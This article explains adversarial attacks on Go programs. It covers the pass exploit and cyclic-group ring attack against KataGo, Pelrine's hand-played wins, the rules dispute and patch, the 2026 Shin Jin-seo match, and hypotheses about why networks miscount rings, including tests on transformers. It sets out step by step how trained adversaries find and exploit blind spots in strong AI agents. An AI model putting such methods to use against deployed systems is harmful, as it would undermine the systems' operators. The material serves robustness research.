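Apart from a small approximation described below, the sampling method exactly models a victim that plays without search. But a victim that searches might find that passing loses and capture the stones almost every time, while the adversary would still value the trap at 0.902. The recursive variant corrects this by running the victim's own search whenever the victim is to move in the adversary's tree.

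| Variant | How it predicts the victim's reply | Cost |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sampling (A-MCTS-S) | Draws from the victim's policy network | About one network evaluation per visit |
| More accurate sampling (A-MCTS-S++) | Also averages the network's output over rotations and reflections of the board, as KataGo does | Up to 8 times as much for simulating the victim |
| Recursive (A-MCTS-R) | Runs the victim's search | Multiplied by roughly the victim's number of visits |
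| Victim model (A-MCTS-VM) | Draws from a copy of the victim's network, retrained to predict the victim's moves in these games | Like sampling, plus the retraining, and it requires the victim's weights |

In the 2022 version of the paper, Wang and colleagues compared the sampling and recursive variants against KataGo with 64 visits. A recursive adversary with 200 visits has about 100 positions in its tree where the victim is to move. Each requires 64 evaluations, and the adversary's own positions add another 100, for a total of 100 × 64 + 100 = 6,500 per move. This adversary won 49% of its games. A sampling adversary with 4,096 visits needed 4,096 evaluations per move and won 54%. The sampling adversary, which searched more but used a less accurate model of the victim, therefore did about as well with somewhat less computation.

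Wang and colleagues say their method is not a major conceptual breakthrough over that of Timbers and colleagues. Their contribution was to attack a much stronger program, and one whose games anyone could inspect.

### How the pass-adversary wins

The first curriculum produced an adversary that won 1,047 of 1,048 games against the strongest KataGo network playing without search. Its training took the equivalent of 20.4 days on a single V100 graphics processor, compared with at least 15,881 days for KataGo. The adversary trained on about 92,000 games and KataGo on about 57 million.

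This "pass-adversary" secures a small corner and lets KataGo surround the rest of the board. It then scatters stones inside KataGo's area that KataGo could easily capture. KataGo passes before it has captured them, the adversary passes too, and the game ends. A 9-by-9 position shows how this can decide the score. The adversary is Black (X) and KataGo is White (O):

```
. . . X O . . . .
. . . X O . . . .
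. . . X O . . X .
. . . X O . . . .
X X X X O . . . .
O O O O O . . . .
. . . . . . . X .
. . X . . . . . .
. . . . . . . . .
```

Two human players would agree that the three isolated black stones are dead. With those stones removed, White would have 61 points plus a komi of 6.5, and Black would have 20. Under Tromp-Taylor rules the three stones stay on the board. An empty region counts for a player only if it touches no stones of the other color, so the 48 empty crossings in White's area count for neither player. White gets 10 points for its stones and 6.5 for komi, a total of 16.5. Black gets 11 points for its stones and 12 for the empty corner, a total of 23, and wins. White could easily have won by continuing to play.

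Wang and colleagues examined 250 of the real games. KataGo passed and lost in 247 of them and won the other three without passing. After KataGo's last move, its value network always gave it more than a 99.5% chance of winning and predicted that it would win by 134.5 points on average. It was actually one move away from losing by an average of 86 points. The adversary's much smaller network predicted the final score to within about 2 points, so these positions are not inherently too hard for a neural network. Wang and colleagues think KataGo misjudged them because they look so different from positions in its self-play games.

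The attack was narrow, and as training went on, the adversary's win rate against the older checkpoint fell to about 22%, even though that checkpoint is the weaker player. However, the older checkpoint had cruder faults, and without search it lost every test game to a script that played random legal moves.

Search also stopped the attack, though the two versions of the paper differ on how much was needed. In the 2022 version, the sampling adversary with 200 visits won 80% of its games against KataGo with 32 visits. In the 2023 version, it won 15% against KataGo with only 8 visits. The recursive variant won 88% at 8 visits but only 8% at 16. By the later figures, the passing trick is almost entirely an attack on KataGo's raw network, which plays about as well as a weak professional.

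### The dispute over the rules

Go players objected that KataGo had not really lost. It had surrounded most of the board and would have won easily by human conventions. In a Reddit thread started by xutw21, Kellin Pelrine, who later joined the research team, suspected that the attack exploited the documentation of the rules rather than the program itself.

The technical question was whether KataGo had trained under the rules under which it lost. Its developers had modified the Tromp-Taylor rules for self-play so that a player did not have to capture dead stones inside "pass-alive" territory. A group is pass-alive if the opponent could never capture it, even if its owner passed every turn. Pelrine argued that this exception covered exactly the stones the adversary left behind, so KataGo would have won under its training rules.

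Adam Gleave, one of the paper's lead authors, replied that the experiments used KataGo's own scoring code with the exception included. The exception did not help KataGo because its territory was not pass-alive. White's territory in the 9-by-9 example is not pass-alive either. White has no completed eyes, so Black could eventually capture the white wall if White only passed. Pelrine then agreed that more than a rules exploit was involved.

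Wang and colleagues answered two further versions of the objection. They had turned off an optional KataGo setting that makes it pass sooner for the convenience of human opponents. KataGo also trained under many different rules and receives the current ones as input, so it could in principle have learned to play each set correctly. The rules in the experiments made up the largest single share of its training games, but KataGo's author estimated that share at only a few percent, or perhaps 10% to 20% if minor differences are ignored.

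A discussion on the forum LessWrong, also titled *Adversarial Policies Beat Professional-Level Go AIs*, further examined what the network should have learned. One of the researchers argued that the network trains to match the results of its search, so it has trained to avoid the mistake whenever the search finds that passing loses. A commenter replied that this holds only for positions that come up in training, where large territories full of hopeless enemy stones may be rare. The commenter saw little reason to fix the problem, since a modest amount of search prevents it and extra caution about passing would annoy human users.

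David Wu, KataGo's main author, thought the research was good overall but objected in the xutw21 thread to calling KataGo near-superhuman at 64 visits. Wu argued that this may be true in ordinary positions, but that a program generally needs more search in positions unlike its training data. In serious matches, KataGo typically uses millions of visits per move.

Wu also gave an example of a similar weakness unrelated to scoring. The "flying dagger" is a complicated opening pattern in which good play involves many unusual moves. Several programs built on AlphaZero's design, including Leela Zero and ELF OpenGo, misjudged some of its variations because they had explored too few of them in self-play. A human who had studied those variations could exploit the error. KataGo handled the pattern well only because its developers had also trained it on variations that people selected.

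KataGo made a genuine error, as the researchers claimed, under rules it had trained on and received as input. But critics had good grounds to argue that the error mattered little in practice, because it nearly disappears at the settings people use. One of the researchers acknowledged on LessWrong that more search solves the problem, and said the team was already working on attacks that did not depend on a technicality.

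### The patch

Wang and colleagues changed KataGo's code to confirm that passing caused the losses. The patched program can pass only when it has no legal moves left outside its own pass-alive territory. It also cannot play inside that territory, where pointless moves might endanger its stones. The pass-adversary lost all 1,600 of its games against the patched program.

The patch makes KataGo play on long after a game is decided, so the average game against the adversary grew from 95 moves to 421, about twice the length of a professional game. It also depends on an algorithm written specifically for Go, and a similar weakness in another domain might have no such simple fix.

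The patch also created a new weakness. In a standoff called seki, whichever player moves in a shared area loses stones there. Passing is often the right choice, but the patched KataGo usually cannot pass. In one position, the original program with 128 visits passes and wins by 8.5 points, while the patched program plays into the seki and can lose by 25.5. Wang and colleagues found this problem when they trained another adversary, this time starting from the weights of an early KataGo network. It repeatedly set up such standoffs and beat the patched program, but it lost to the original.

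According to the research team's website, FAR AI's *Adversarial policies in Go*, the patch was mainly meant to push the attacker toward something more interesting. With the passing trick blocked, Wang and colleagues trained a new adversary from random weights on a much longer curriculum of 28 stages. It first played an early KataGo network as small as its own and worked up to the strongest network playing without search. The later stages kept that network and increased its search from 2 visits to 131,072. From 2 visits onward, the adversary had to win 75% of its games before moving on. It learned to capture a large ring-shaped group of KataGo's stones, a method that also worked against the unpatched program at superhuman settings.

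## 2023 to 2026: the cyclic attack, by machine and by hand

A cyclic group is a large connected group of stones that closes into a ring around other stones. In this invented position, KataGo's stones (O) form such a ring, and the adversary's stones (X) press on it from inside and outside:

```
. . . . . . . . .
. . X X X X X . .
. X O O O O O X .
. X O X X X O X .
. X O X . X O . .
. X O X X X O X .
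. X O O O O O X .
. . X X X X X . .
. . . . . . . . .
```

KataGo's 16 stones have one liberty, the gap on the right. If it is the adversary's turn, it plays there and captures the whole ring. If it is KataGo's turn, it can play in the center, which is the last liberty of the adversary's eight stones inside. That captures them and gives the ring nine liberties. Counting liberties is enough to see that whoever moves next wins the fight, but KataGo tends to rate such rings as safe, probably because its network miscounts their liberties.

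### One game from start to finish

Wang and colleagues describe a typical game in which the adversary, playing White, beat the patched KataGo at 1,600 visits. The adversary opened with poor moves, and before move 10 KataGo estimated its chance of winning at over 90%. A strong human would also have been happy with KataGo's position.

On move 20, the adversary began to build a small square group, dead by ordinary standards, in one quarter of the board. Elsewhere, the adversary played close to the edges and let KataGo dominate the center. The researchers suspect that this helps later, because KataGo is so strong in the center that it will ignore moves there.

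On move 74, the adversary began using its dead stones. Over more than 100 moves, it surrounded KataGo's stones in the top left, which had formed a ring around the small group. KataGo could have saved the ring at any time before move 189 and still won by a huge margin. The saving moves were simple, and the team's Go expert thought that even someone who had played for only a few months might have found them, but KataGo played elsewhere. The adversary's move 189 cut off the last escape, and the remaining 109 moves did not change the outcome.

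In this game the inner group was dead, meaning that KataGo could have captured it given time, but it stayed on the board long enough to help trap the ring. Some descriptions of the attack say instead that the inner group is alive and only looks dead to KataGo.

KataGo's value network typically gives KataGo more than a 99% chance of winning for most of such a game. The estimate then collapses, often one move before the capture. In some games it first swings back and forth. In one of these, a ko fight between moves 248 and 272 repeatedly reversed the prediction. The adversary's estimates change more slowly and are less confident.

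### Results at different levels of search

The adversary used 600 visits per move in all of these matches:

| KataGo's search | Version of KataGo | Games | Adversary's win rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | Patched | 1,048 | 100% |
| None | Unpatched | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 visits | Patched | 1,052 | 95.7% |
| 4,096 visits | Unpatched | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million visits | Unpatched | 50 | 82% |
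| 10 million visits | Unpatched | 50 | 72% |

Unlike the passing trick, the ring attack works even against heavy search. It also beats the unpatched program, so it is not a side effect of the patch. The last two figures are less precise because they come from only 50 games each, and the 95% confidence interval for the 72% runs from about 58% to 84%. To finish those games in a reasonable time, the researchers ran up to 1,024 search threads in parallel, which makes KataGo somewhat weaker than it would be with the same number of visits on a single thread. Even so, ten million visits take more than an hour per move on high-end consumer hardware.

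More search does help KataGo. Wang and colleagues took ten games that KataGo, using 1,600 visits, had lost to an earlier version of the adversary, and found the last position in each where KataGo could still have won. With 500,000 visits, KataGo chose a winning move in eight of the ten.

The final adversary, which had trained against victims that searched far more, set deeper traps. In a sample of its wins against KataGo at ten million visits, the capture came an average of 8.4 moves after KataGo's last chance to win, compared with 6.4 for the earlier adversary against KataGo at 1,600 visits. Two extra moves matter because the number of possible continuations multiplies with every move the program looks ahead. The researchers also tested KataGo on five positions from games it had lost at a million visits, and even with a billion visits for each position, it chose a losing move in all five.

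When the attack fails, the adversary loses by a wide margin, because it gives up most of the board to set its trap. The sample games on FAR AI's website include losses by 231.5 and 282.5 points, as well as wins by more than 100. The expert examined ten of the adversary's defeats and found a ring, or a ring with one stone missing, in every one. In four, the adversary could have captured the ring immediately or on its next turn but let KataGo save it. In the other six, KataGo broke out of the encirclement, though mostly with moves it might have played anyway to tidy up a won game.

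Some of these failures occurred because the adversary modeled KataGo as playing without search. It delayed captures because it predicted that KataGo would keep failing to respond to the danger. The adversary had a winning position in five of the nine games it lost to KataGo at a million visits. When the researchers replayed those five positions with the recursive search, which simulates the victim's search, the adversary found the right move every time, although one position required 100,000 simulated visits. The win rates in the table therefore probably understate how exploitable KataGo was.

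### How the strategy developed

The adversary trained for 545 million steps and did not make rings at first. Its early wins followed no pattern that the expert could recognize. After about 220 million steps, it was luring KataGo into building large groups, only some of them rings, that had few liberties and were surrounded by ko fights and loose stones. This strategy consistently beat KataGo without search but almost never beat it at 4,096 visits.

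Rings became the adversary's main method at around 270 million steps. It still struggled against search until nearly 500 million steps, by which point it had learned to make the decisive move further ahead of the capture. It won only on boards of at least 12 by 12, where it built rings.

As the adversary got better at beating strong networks, its win rate against the small, early KataGo network at the start of its curriculum fell. When far ahead, this network played many unnecessary defensive moves, as human beginners do, and some of them happened to save the group. The expert did not think it understood the trap any better than the stronger networks did.

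### What the attack cost

Wang and colleagues estimate that training the adversary took the equivalent of 2,223 days on one V100 graphics processor, at most about 14% of the computation used to train KataGo. An earlier version of the adversary, trained with 4.7% of KataGo's training computation, won 65% of its games against the patched program at 4,096 visits, and one trained with 7.6% won 94%.

The 14% depends on an estimate of KataGo's cost. Its developers had documented 6,730 V100 days of training, which produced a network trained on 1.23 billion rows of data. Volunteers' computers did the rest of the work, and the victim network had trained on 2.90 billion rows. Wang and colleagues scaled up the documented cost in proportion:

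$$6{,}730 \times \frac{2.90}{1.23} \approx 15{,}900$$

They treat this as a minimum because the later data came from larger networks that searched more. If KataGo used more compute, the adversary's share would be smaller, falling to 10% at about 22,000 days. The estimate could also be too high, since KataGo saves computation by reusing stored evaluations and may have done so more often in the volunteers' run.

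The adversary trained on about a million games, less than 2% of KataGo's total. Its share of KataGo's training compute was larger because the victim searched so heavily in the later games that each one took a lot of compute.

### A novice beats the adversary

Tony Wang, the novice on the research team, beat the cyclic adversary by 36.5 points as Black and 65.5 as White, according to *Human games*, a page on the project's website. He also beat the pass-adversary by more than 250 points with either color. The cyclic adversary is therefore the better Go player, but still a poor one, which fits the beginner's rank it earned on the public server.

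The test was slightly unfair to the adversary, which used KataGo's network to predict its human opponent's moves. Wang and colleagues doubt that a better model of the opponent would have changed the result, because the attack transferred poorly even between different versions of KataGo.

According to the spinning top model, cycles like the one between the novice, the adversary and KataGo should be rare near the top of the skill range, and KataGo was about as close to the top as any program available. The cycle also includes a superhuman program and two beginners, so the upset is much larger than one between players of similar strength.

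### Other Go programs

The researchers tested whether the attack transfers by running the adversary, without further training, against Leela Zero with up to 40,000 visits and ELF OpenGo with 80,000. At these settings both programs usually beat KataGo with 128 visits, a level Wang and colleagues consider superhuman. The adversary's search still predicted its opponents' moves as if they were KataGo's. It won 8 of 132 games against Leela Zero (6.1%) and 5 of 142 against ELF OpenGo (3.5%).

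These win rates look negligible until one converts them to ratings. Under the Elo system, a player who wins a fraction p of games is expected to be this many points weaker than the opponent:

$$400 \times \log_{10}\frac{1-p}{p}$$

Under the Elo formula, the adversary's 3.5% win rate against ELF OpenGo corresponds to a rating gap of about 576 points, and its 6.1% against Leela Zero to about 475. One of the researchers made a similar calculation in a LessWrong thread. The top human was rated 3,828 at the time, so a person who won 3.5% of games against that player would be rated around 3,250, among the world's best 250. ELF OpenGo is stronger than any human, yet the adversary that won 3.5% of games against it loses to a weak amateur.

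With only five wins, the 95% confidence interval for the win rate is wide, running from about 1% to 8%, which corresponds to a gap of roughly 420 to 770 Elo points. The conversion also assumes that results are transitive, which the adversary's other results contradict. The estimated gap is best read as a measure of how surprising the wins are. A beginner would normally be rated far more than 770 points below ELF OpenGo.

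The low win rates also understate the other programs' weakness, since nobody had trained an adversary against them. Wu entered test positions into Leela Zero, ELF OpenGo and MiniGo, another independent program built on AlphaZero's design, and found that all three badly misjudged rings. Each program's preferred moves could also make rings easier or harder to set up, but Wu thought the lack of dedicated training was the bigger reason for the low win rates. Later attacks on these programs by hand support this view.

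### People learn the attack

Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur whom Wang and colleagues describe as a Go expert, studied the adversary's game records and then played the strategy without computer assistance. The plan has three stages:

1. Place a small group where KataGo will surround it, so that the surrounding stones form a ring.
2. Surround the ring.
3. Make the capture certain before the program defends.

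The player also has to secure enough of the rest of the board for the capture to win the game. The table gives the approximate timing in four of Pelrine's wins. JBXKata005, a customized version of KataGo run by someone outside the team, was the strongest program then available on KGS, a public Go server.

| Opponent | Inner group in place | Ring surrounded | Program resigned |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
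| KataGo, 100,000 visits | Move 36 | Move 122 | Move 210 |
| Leela Zero, 100,000 visits | Move 61 | Move 156 | Move 199 |
| JBXKata005 | Move 41 | Move 133 | Move 237 |
| JBXKata005 with nine handicap stones | Move 38 | Move 141 | Move 227 |

In the first game, Pelrine arranged the stones so that closing the ring was KataGo's best move at that point. KataGo made its mistake later, when it failed to defend.

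Pelrine won 14 of 15 even games against JBXKata005. In the one loss, Pelrine still captured a ring, but the program had enough points elsewhere to win. Pelrine also beat the program after giving it handicaps of three, five and nine stones, which the weaker player places on the board before the game starts. A human professional who received nine would beat practically any opponent. Pelrine won six of nine games against Leela Zero at 4,096 visits.

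Other people have since used the attack against KataGo, Leela Zero, ELF OpenGo, Sai and FineArt, a strong Chinese program. Wang and colleagues list these successes without the players' ranks, so the list does not show how much skill the attack requires. Tony Wang's games do not show this either, because he beat the adversary, which is much easier than beating KataGo. Pelrine's four losses suggest that the attack can fail even for a strong amateur. A beginner might understand the idea and still fail to keep the encirclement intact for 100 moves.

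### Did a human really beat the machine?

One commenter in the LessWrong thread objected that a machine had found the strategy, in a training run that used 7% to 14% as much compute as KataGo's own. The commenter compared this to querying a perfect simulation of the chess champion Magnus Carlsen millions of times to find a flaw, and doubted whether a win found that way would really be the human's. Another commenter replied that any serious player would study Carlsen's games with a computer and use whatever it found.

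The objection is right about the discovery. KataGo had been public since 2019 and many enthusiasts and professionals used it, but as far as the researchers know, none of them had exploited this weakness. The objection is much less convincing about the games themselves. Pelrine learned a general plan and adapted it to different programs and handicaps, rather than memorizing a winning line, which would have failed as soon as the program varied its moves. For anyone who wants to know whether a program has a weakness, it also matters little who found it first. A weakness that a person can exploit after a large computation has found it is arguably more troubling than one that requires a computer every time.

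People also disagreed about the word "superhuman". Wu had objected to calling KataGo near-superhuman at 64 visits, and the 2022 paper's title used only "professional-level". The title changed to "superhuman" in 2023, when the attack worked at thousands or millions of visits. A reader in the LessWrong thread still wondered whether Pelrine had beaten a weakened KataGo, since 100,000 visits is a hundredth of the ten million used in the largest experiment. But the researchers estimated that KataGo passes the best human at around 128 visits, so 100,000 is far more than it needs to be superhuman.

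KataGo was superhuman in the sense that it could beat the best humans when they played normal Go, but not in the sense that no human could beat it. Wang and colleagues use the word in the first sense and distinguish average performance from worst-case performance. That usage seems reasonable, provided nobody takes a high rating as evidence about the worst case. KataGo's rating was only an indirect estimate of its strength, but a match in July 2026 tested it directly against the best human player.

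### Shin Jin-seo's match against KataGo

Shin Jin-seo of South Korea, the world's top-ranked player, beat KataGo 2–1 in Seoul. He received two handicap stones in every game. KataGo ran on four Nvidia RTX 3090 graphics cards, according to *第三次围棋“人机大战”开打* (2026), a report in the Chinese newspaper 羊城晚报. KataGo had 20 seconds per move and could not calculate during Shin's turns, while Shin had five hours, then 30 seconds per move.

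Shin lost the first game. KataGo played an unusual opening, and Shin said afterward that the third move had made all his preparation useless. He avoided fighting and made no clear mistake in the opening, but his lead shrank. A slight error on move 90 then forced him to try to kill a group of white stones in the center, and he failed.

In the second game, Shin chose the Flying Dagger, a complicated opening that several older programs had misjudged. According to 羊城晚报's *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026), however, he chose it because it settles a large part of the board early, which left KataGo less room to catch up. KataGo recovered ground in the middle of the game, and at one point Shin thought he was losing, but he won by 4.5 points.

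Shin won the third game by 11.5 points. 观察者网's *受让两子，世界排名第一韩国棋手赢了AI* (2026), which draws on the South Korean news agency Yonhap, describes a quiet contest over territory, which fit his stated plan to avoid fights. On move 80 he launched an attack that gave him a strong position from the top of the board to the center, which he turned into territory.

None of these accounts mentions a captured ring or a premature pass. The only link to a known weakness is the Flying Dagger, an opening on which KataGo's developers had given it extra training years earlier. Shin's wins therefore look like ordinary strong play with a two-stone head start, worth about 17 points by one report's estimate and 18.5 by the other's. Shin won by 4.5 points in one game and 11.5 in the other, so KataGo gained roughly 13 points in the first and 7 in the second. Shin may have given up some of those points deliberately, since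 players who are ahead often trade points for safety. But the scores are not evidence that he would have won without the handicap.

Pelrine's wins were very different from Shin's. Shin received two stones and kept that lead by playing the kind of Go that would also beat a human. Pelrine gave the program nine stones, fell far behind and won through one enormous capture. The same plan worked repeatedly and against several programs.

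Lee Sedol's only win against AlphaGo, in 2016, is harder to classify. According to 羊城晚报, his move 78 in the fourth game led AlphaGo into a series of elementary mistakes, which resembles a blind spot. But Lee found the move while playing at full strength, and he lost the next game, so he had not discovered a method he could use at will.

Some reports of Shin's victory blurred these distinctions. In September 2026, PC Gamer's *Go grandmaster becomes first human to win series against advanced AI engine* called him the first human to defeat KataGo, overlooking earlier wins by Pelrine and others. 천 (2026), in *'인류 대표' 신진서, 2점으로 AI 뛰어넘었다…혈투 끝에 4집반승*, more carefully described the second game as the first win over KataGo in an official match, though with a two-stone handicap.

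### Ke Jie on playing "stupid"

A month after the match, the Chinese champion Ke Jie, who lost 0–3 to AlphaGo in 2017, said in a livestream that people could now beat the best Go programs by pretending to be stupid. According to 三言财经's *围棋八冠王柯洁分享必赢AI方式* (2026), Ke said researchers had used a very weak program to beat a strong one, and humans had then learned to do the same. The human plays messy moves, the program follows along, and it gradually loses its advantage. Ke said this works even when the program has nine extra stones, and stressed that such wins come from a bug and not from real strength.

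This is almost certainly the cyclic attack, since the weak program that beats a strong one and the nine-stone handicap both match the work of Wang and colleagues. The adversary's moves look stupid but serve a specific plan, and messy play alone is not enough. The researchers also tested simple scripts that played at random, along the edges, in a spiral or as a mirror image of KataGo's moves. The edge script did best, winning 45% of its games as White against the unpatched KataGo without search, but none of the scripts worked well once KataGo used four visits.

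Ke also said that he would certainly have beaten AlphaGo if he had known about the bug. DeepMind never released AlphaGo, so outsiders cannot test this. Wu found the weakness in every independent program of similar design that he examined, so AlphaGo plausibly had it too. Knowing about it would not have guaranteed a win, though, since Leela Zero won three of its nine games against Pelrine. Current versions of KataGo are harder to attack than the one in the 2023 paper, because KataGo has been training on ring positions since December 2022.

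## 2020 to 2025: why the networks misread rings of stones

David Wu knew that other Go programs shared KataGo's trouble with rings before anyone had trained an adversary to build them. In RobertJasiek's *Kellin Pelrine Beats AI*, a thread on a Go forum, Wu said that Leela Zero, ELF OpenGo and probably MiniGo were tested around 2020 or 2021, when the weakness was first noticed. Different teams had trained these programs, so a bug in KataGo's own code could not be the cause. The programs all shared AlphaZero's basic design, which combines self-play with a convolutional neural network.

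A convolutional network processes the board in layers, each of which recalculates a set of numbers for every point using only the previous layer's numbers for that point and its immediate neighbors. Information therefore travels across the board one point per layer. Wu compared this to a game of telephone. Leela Chess Zero, a chess program based on AlphaZero, has had related trouble. Its convolutional networks often missed ideas involving squares far apart, according to Lc0's *Transformer Progress* (2024).

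### Counting along a line and around a ring

Wu suspects that the network judges the strength of a group by passing partial counts of liberties along its stones in both directions. At each stone, it adds the liberties found there to the count arriving from one side and passes the sum to the other.

The following calculation illustrates the hypothesis. Nobody has found this exact procedure inside a network. Number the stones of a line from west to east, and let ℓ(i) be the number of liberties credited to stone i. After t layers, the counts that stone i passes to the east and to the west are

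$$E_t(i) = \ell(i) + E_{t-1}(i-1), \qquad W_t(i) = \ell(i) + W_{t-1}(i+1)$$

All counts start at zero. The network's estimate for the whole group, as calculated at stone i, is the sum of the stone's own liberties and the two counts that reach it. Suppose a line of five stones has three liberties, next to the first, third and fifth stones. After enough layers, the counts settle at these values:

| Stone | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
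| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Own liberties | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Count from the west | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Count from the east | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Estimate for the group | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Every stone ends up with the correct total, and further layers do not change it, because each count stops at the end of the line. The method also works for a group with branches, as long as no branches rejoin.

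In a ring, the counts never reach an end. The invented position in the previous section has a ring of 16 stones with a single liberty, and each count adds that same liberty once per lap. The table gives the estimate at a stone that does not touch the liberty, both for the ring and for the same stones after an enemy stone has replaced one corner.

| Layers | Closed ring | Broken ring | Correct number |
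| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 16 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 32 | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| 48 | 6 | 1 | 1 |

A real network would not overcount this regularly, since it learns separate weights for each layer and need not apply the same rule in all of them. But the comparison shows why changing one stone could greatly affect the network's output while hardly affecting the game.

The networks should have no trouble with small rings, such as the stones around a one-point eye, because a few layers are enough to recognize the whole shape and such eyes are extremely common.

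### Why a network might learn the wrong rule

Wu contrasts two rules that a network could learn. The first collects all the empty points next to the group into a set and counts them, so each point counts once. The second adds up liberties stone by stone:

```
count(stone, previous):
    total = number of empty points next to stone
    for each adjacent stone of the same color, except previous:
        total = total + count(adjacent stone, stone)
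    return total
```

This version is simplified, and Wu's includes a correction for empty points that the group touches from several sides. The rule avoids stepping straight back to the stone it came from, but it keeps no record of the other stones it has visited, so on a ring it would run forever. Programmers often make the same error in code that explores a network, and it goes unnoticed until the network contains a loop.

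The first rule is mathematically neater, but the second needs less memory during the calculation, so it is easier to build from layers that only exchange information with their neighbors. The two rules differ only on rings, and Wu estimated that large rings that are not safe for other reasons occur naturally in less than 0.1% of games. A network that uses the second rule is right almost all the time, so training does little to make it devote capacity to a better one.

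Even some of the rare rings don't correct the mistake. In another forum thread, luigi's *Ars Technica article about go*, Wu pointed out that ring-shaped groups are often alive. A "false" eye is one that its owner will eventually have to fill in to keep the surrounding stones connected. In a ring, those stones may already be connected around the other side, so the false eye can work as a real one. Go players call a group that lives this way a two-headed dragon. If a network rates such a group as safe because it has counted something twice, its answer is correct only by luck, and the game's result reinforces the faulty rule.

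In the discussion with Wu, one commenter considered KataGo's error evidence against the natural abstraction hypothesis, the idea that different learners tend to converge on the same concepts. Liberties are a simple, clearly defined concept, yet KataGo had apparently learned something slightly different. Wu replied that the correct rule and the one KataGo learned are both simple in their own way, and that when the data barely distinguishes them, a small difference in how easy they are to learn can decide which one the network learns.

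### Miscounted liberties or miscounted eyes

Liberties may not be the best way to test the hypothesis, though they are the easiest way to explain it. KataGo's input includes information about each group's liberties, so its mistake is unlikely to come only from failing to count adjacent empty points. Leela Zero makes the same mistake without this information.

Wu has since suggested that networks probably track something closer to what strong players call fighting liberties, the number of moves an opponent would realistically need to capture a group. For example, a group with two liberties, one of them an eye, has three fighting liberties if the opponent must make a preparatory move before it can safely fill the other liberty. The number can also depend on a ko or on which enemy group is in the fight. A network might handle all this with many overlapping rules of thumb, in which case no single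 count would be visible inside it.

Wu therefore recommended studying eyes first. The network only needs to count to two, and a group with two eyes is alive whatever surrounds it. If a ring has one eye and the network counts it again after a full lap, it will treat the group as permanently safe. Overcounting liberties has less predictable effects. A group with no eyes is dead if all the groups around it are alive, however many liberties it seems to have, so a network might evaluate that position correctly despite the wrong count. In Wu's tests, the programs misjudged eyes in the same way as liberties.

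### Evidence from edited positions and activations

Wu based the hypothesis mainly on edited positions. When a network misjudged a ring, breaking the ring usually corrected the evaluation, even if the stones inside were still completely surrounded. Whether the ring's liberties were on the outside or shared with the stones inside made no consistent difference. One reader had doubted that rings were the full explanation, because KataGo solves other problems in which a group's liberties are in its interior. Wu took this as evidence for the hypothesis, since the network handled those problems well without a large ring.

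KataGo predicts who will own each point at the end of the game. This made these tests more informative than a single estimate of the winning chances would have, because it shows which groups the network predicts will survive. Years earlier, Wu had also trained networks with too few layers for information to cross the whole board. Wu wrote in RobertJasiek's thread that these networks correctly rated stones near a group's eyes as alive but gave less certain predictions for more distant stones in the same group. This supports the idea that information about eyes travels gradually along a group, although it does not show what happens when the group is a ring.

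Wang and colleagues examined the activations of KataGo's network using three positions with rings, one constructed by hand and two based on real games. For each, they made a second version, recoloring one or two stones or moving one stone by a single space so that the ring was no longer closed. The edits hardly affected the score and did not change which groups were alive or the best move.

Each of the network's channels holds one number for each point on the board. In the 26th layer, two of the 256 channels differed between the versions across the entire board. The difference was weaker in the position where the ring was alive, and it disappeared in a control position where the ring was already broken and the edit was irrelevant.

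The researchers also compared nine versions of the network from successive stages of training, the last two of which had trained on ring positions. Given a ring from a real game, these two differed from the attacked version much more than the others did. The differences were small up to about layer 11 and became especially clear around layers 21 and 22. The same two channels in layer 26 stood out again. Because the differences begin in earlier layers, Wang and colleagues say these channels may not be the root cause.

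The channels could also reflect the result of the error. In the two positions with dead rings, closing the ring greatly changed many versions' estimates of who was winning. A channel that recorded the expected winner would then differ across the whole board, but would differ little or not at all when the edit did not affect the outcome. The experiment shows that KataGo processes closed rings differently, but not that it passes a count around them.

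Haoxing Du, who has studied Leela Zero's network, said in the discussion with Wu that a group that had looked into a problem related to liberty counting had not gotten very far. Du expected it would not be very hard to get a rough idea of why the attack works. When RobertJasiek asked how anyone could know what a network had generalized, Wu answered, "Definitely it's not proven!" Wu put the probability at more than 70% that both halves of the explanation, the convolutional network and the shortage of data, are broadly right, even if some details are wrong.

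### Replacing the convolutional network

One way to test the first half is to use a transformer, the type of network behind modern language models. Each of its layers uses attention, a mechanism that lets the calculation for one part of the input draw directly on every other part. Wu was unsure whether a transformer would handle rings better.

The researchers who attacked KataGo had already tried convolutional networks that process larger neighborhoods in each step, without any improvement. But those networks were trained on KataGo's old games, so they could have learned its mistakes too. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024), Tseng, McLean and colleagues avoided this problem by training a transformer only on games it had played against itself.

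Their network divides the board into patches of two by two points and has 16 layers. They trained a 4-layer network first, then an 8-layer one, and trained each larger network on the smaller ones' games before it started to play its own. The whole process took the equivalent of 563 days on a V100 graphics processor. They trained without KataGo's collection of hand-picked positions because they did not have it.

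The program's estimated rating was 3,863 points when it used 32,768 visits per move, just below 3,877, the highest rating any human had reached. With 65,536 visits, the estimate rose to 3,974. A slightly weaker setup, which split the same number of visits among 64 parallel threads, reached ninth place on the KGS server. In its three games against professionals, the program beat Yilun Yang by 12 points, lost to Ryan Li, and beat Li by 4 points in a rematch, according to *Vision transformer*, a page on FAR AI's website.

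Without further training, the original cyclic adversary won 2.5% of its games against the transformer at 512 visits. Tseng and colleagues then trained the adversary against the transformer for another 409 GPU-days. The retrained adversary won 78% of its games at 65,536 visits, where the transformer was probably stronger than any human.

The new adversary fills the board with stones and tends to build a small group inside the ring. In one game described in *Vision transformer*, the program captured that inner group on move 255, which would normally have ended the danger. The adversary then placed new stones in the same space, and by move 283 the program could no longer save the ring. Kellin Pelrine also beat the transformer by hand at 65,536 visits. Pelrine made sure the groups around the ring had many liberties, so the program would have had to detect the threat early to escape.

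Tseng and colleagues built a smaller demonstration on an 11-by-11 board. Black is winning, but the transformer with 512 visits gave White a 79.9% chance of winning on average. When the researchers swapped one stone to break the ring, White's estimated chance fell to 1.7%. In this position, more search corrected the network's initial error. With 2,048 visits, the transformer gave White only 6.5% even with the ring closed.

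The team also trained a convolutional network as a control, using the same self-play procedure. The transformer's adversary beat this network too, which suggests that the attack is not specific to transformers. The control network became vulnerable to the original adversary at a lower playing strength than the transformer did, so transformers may be slightly more robust. Both networks generally became more vulnerable as they trained and got stronger.

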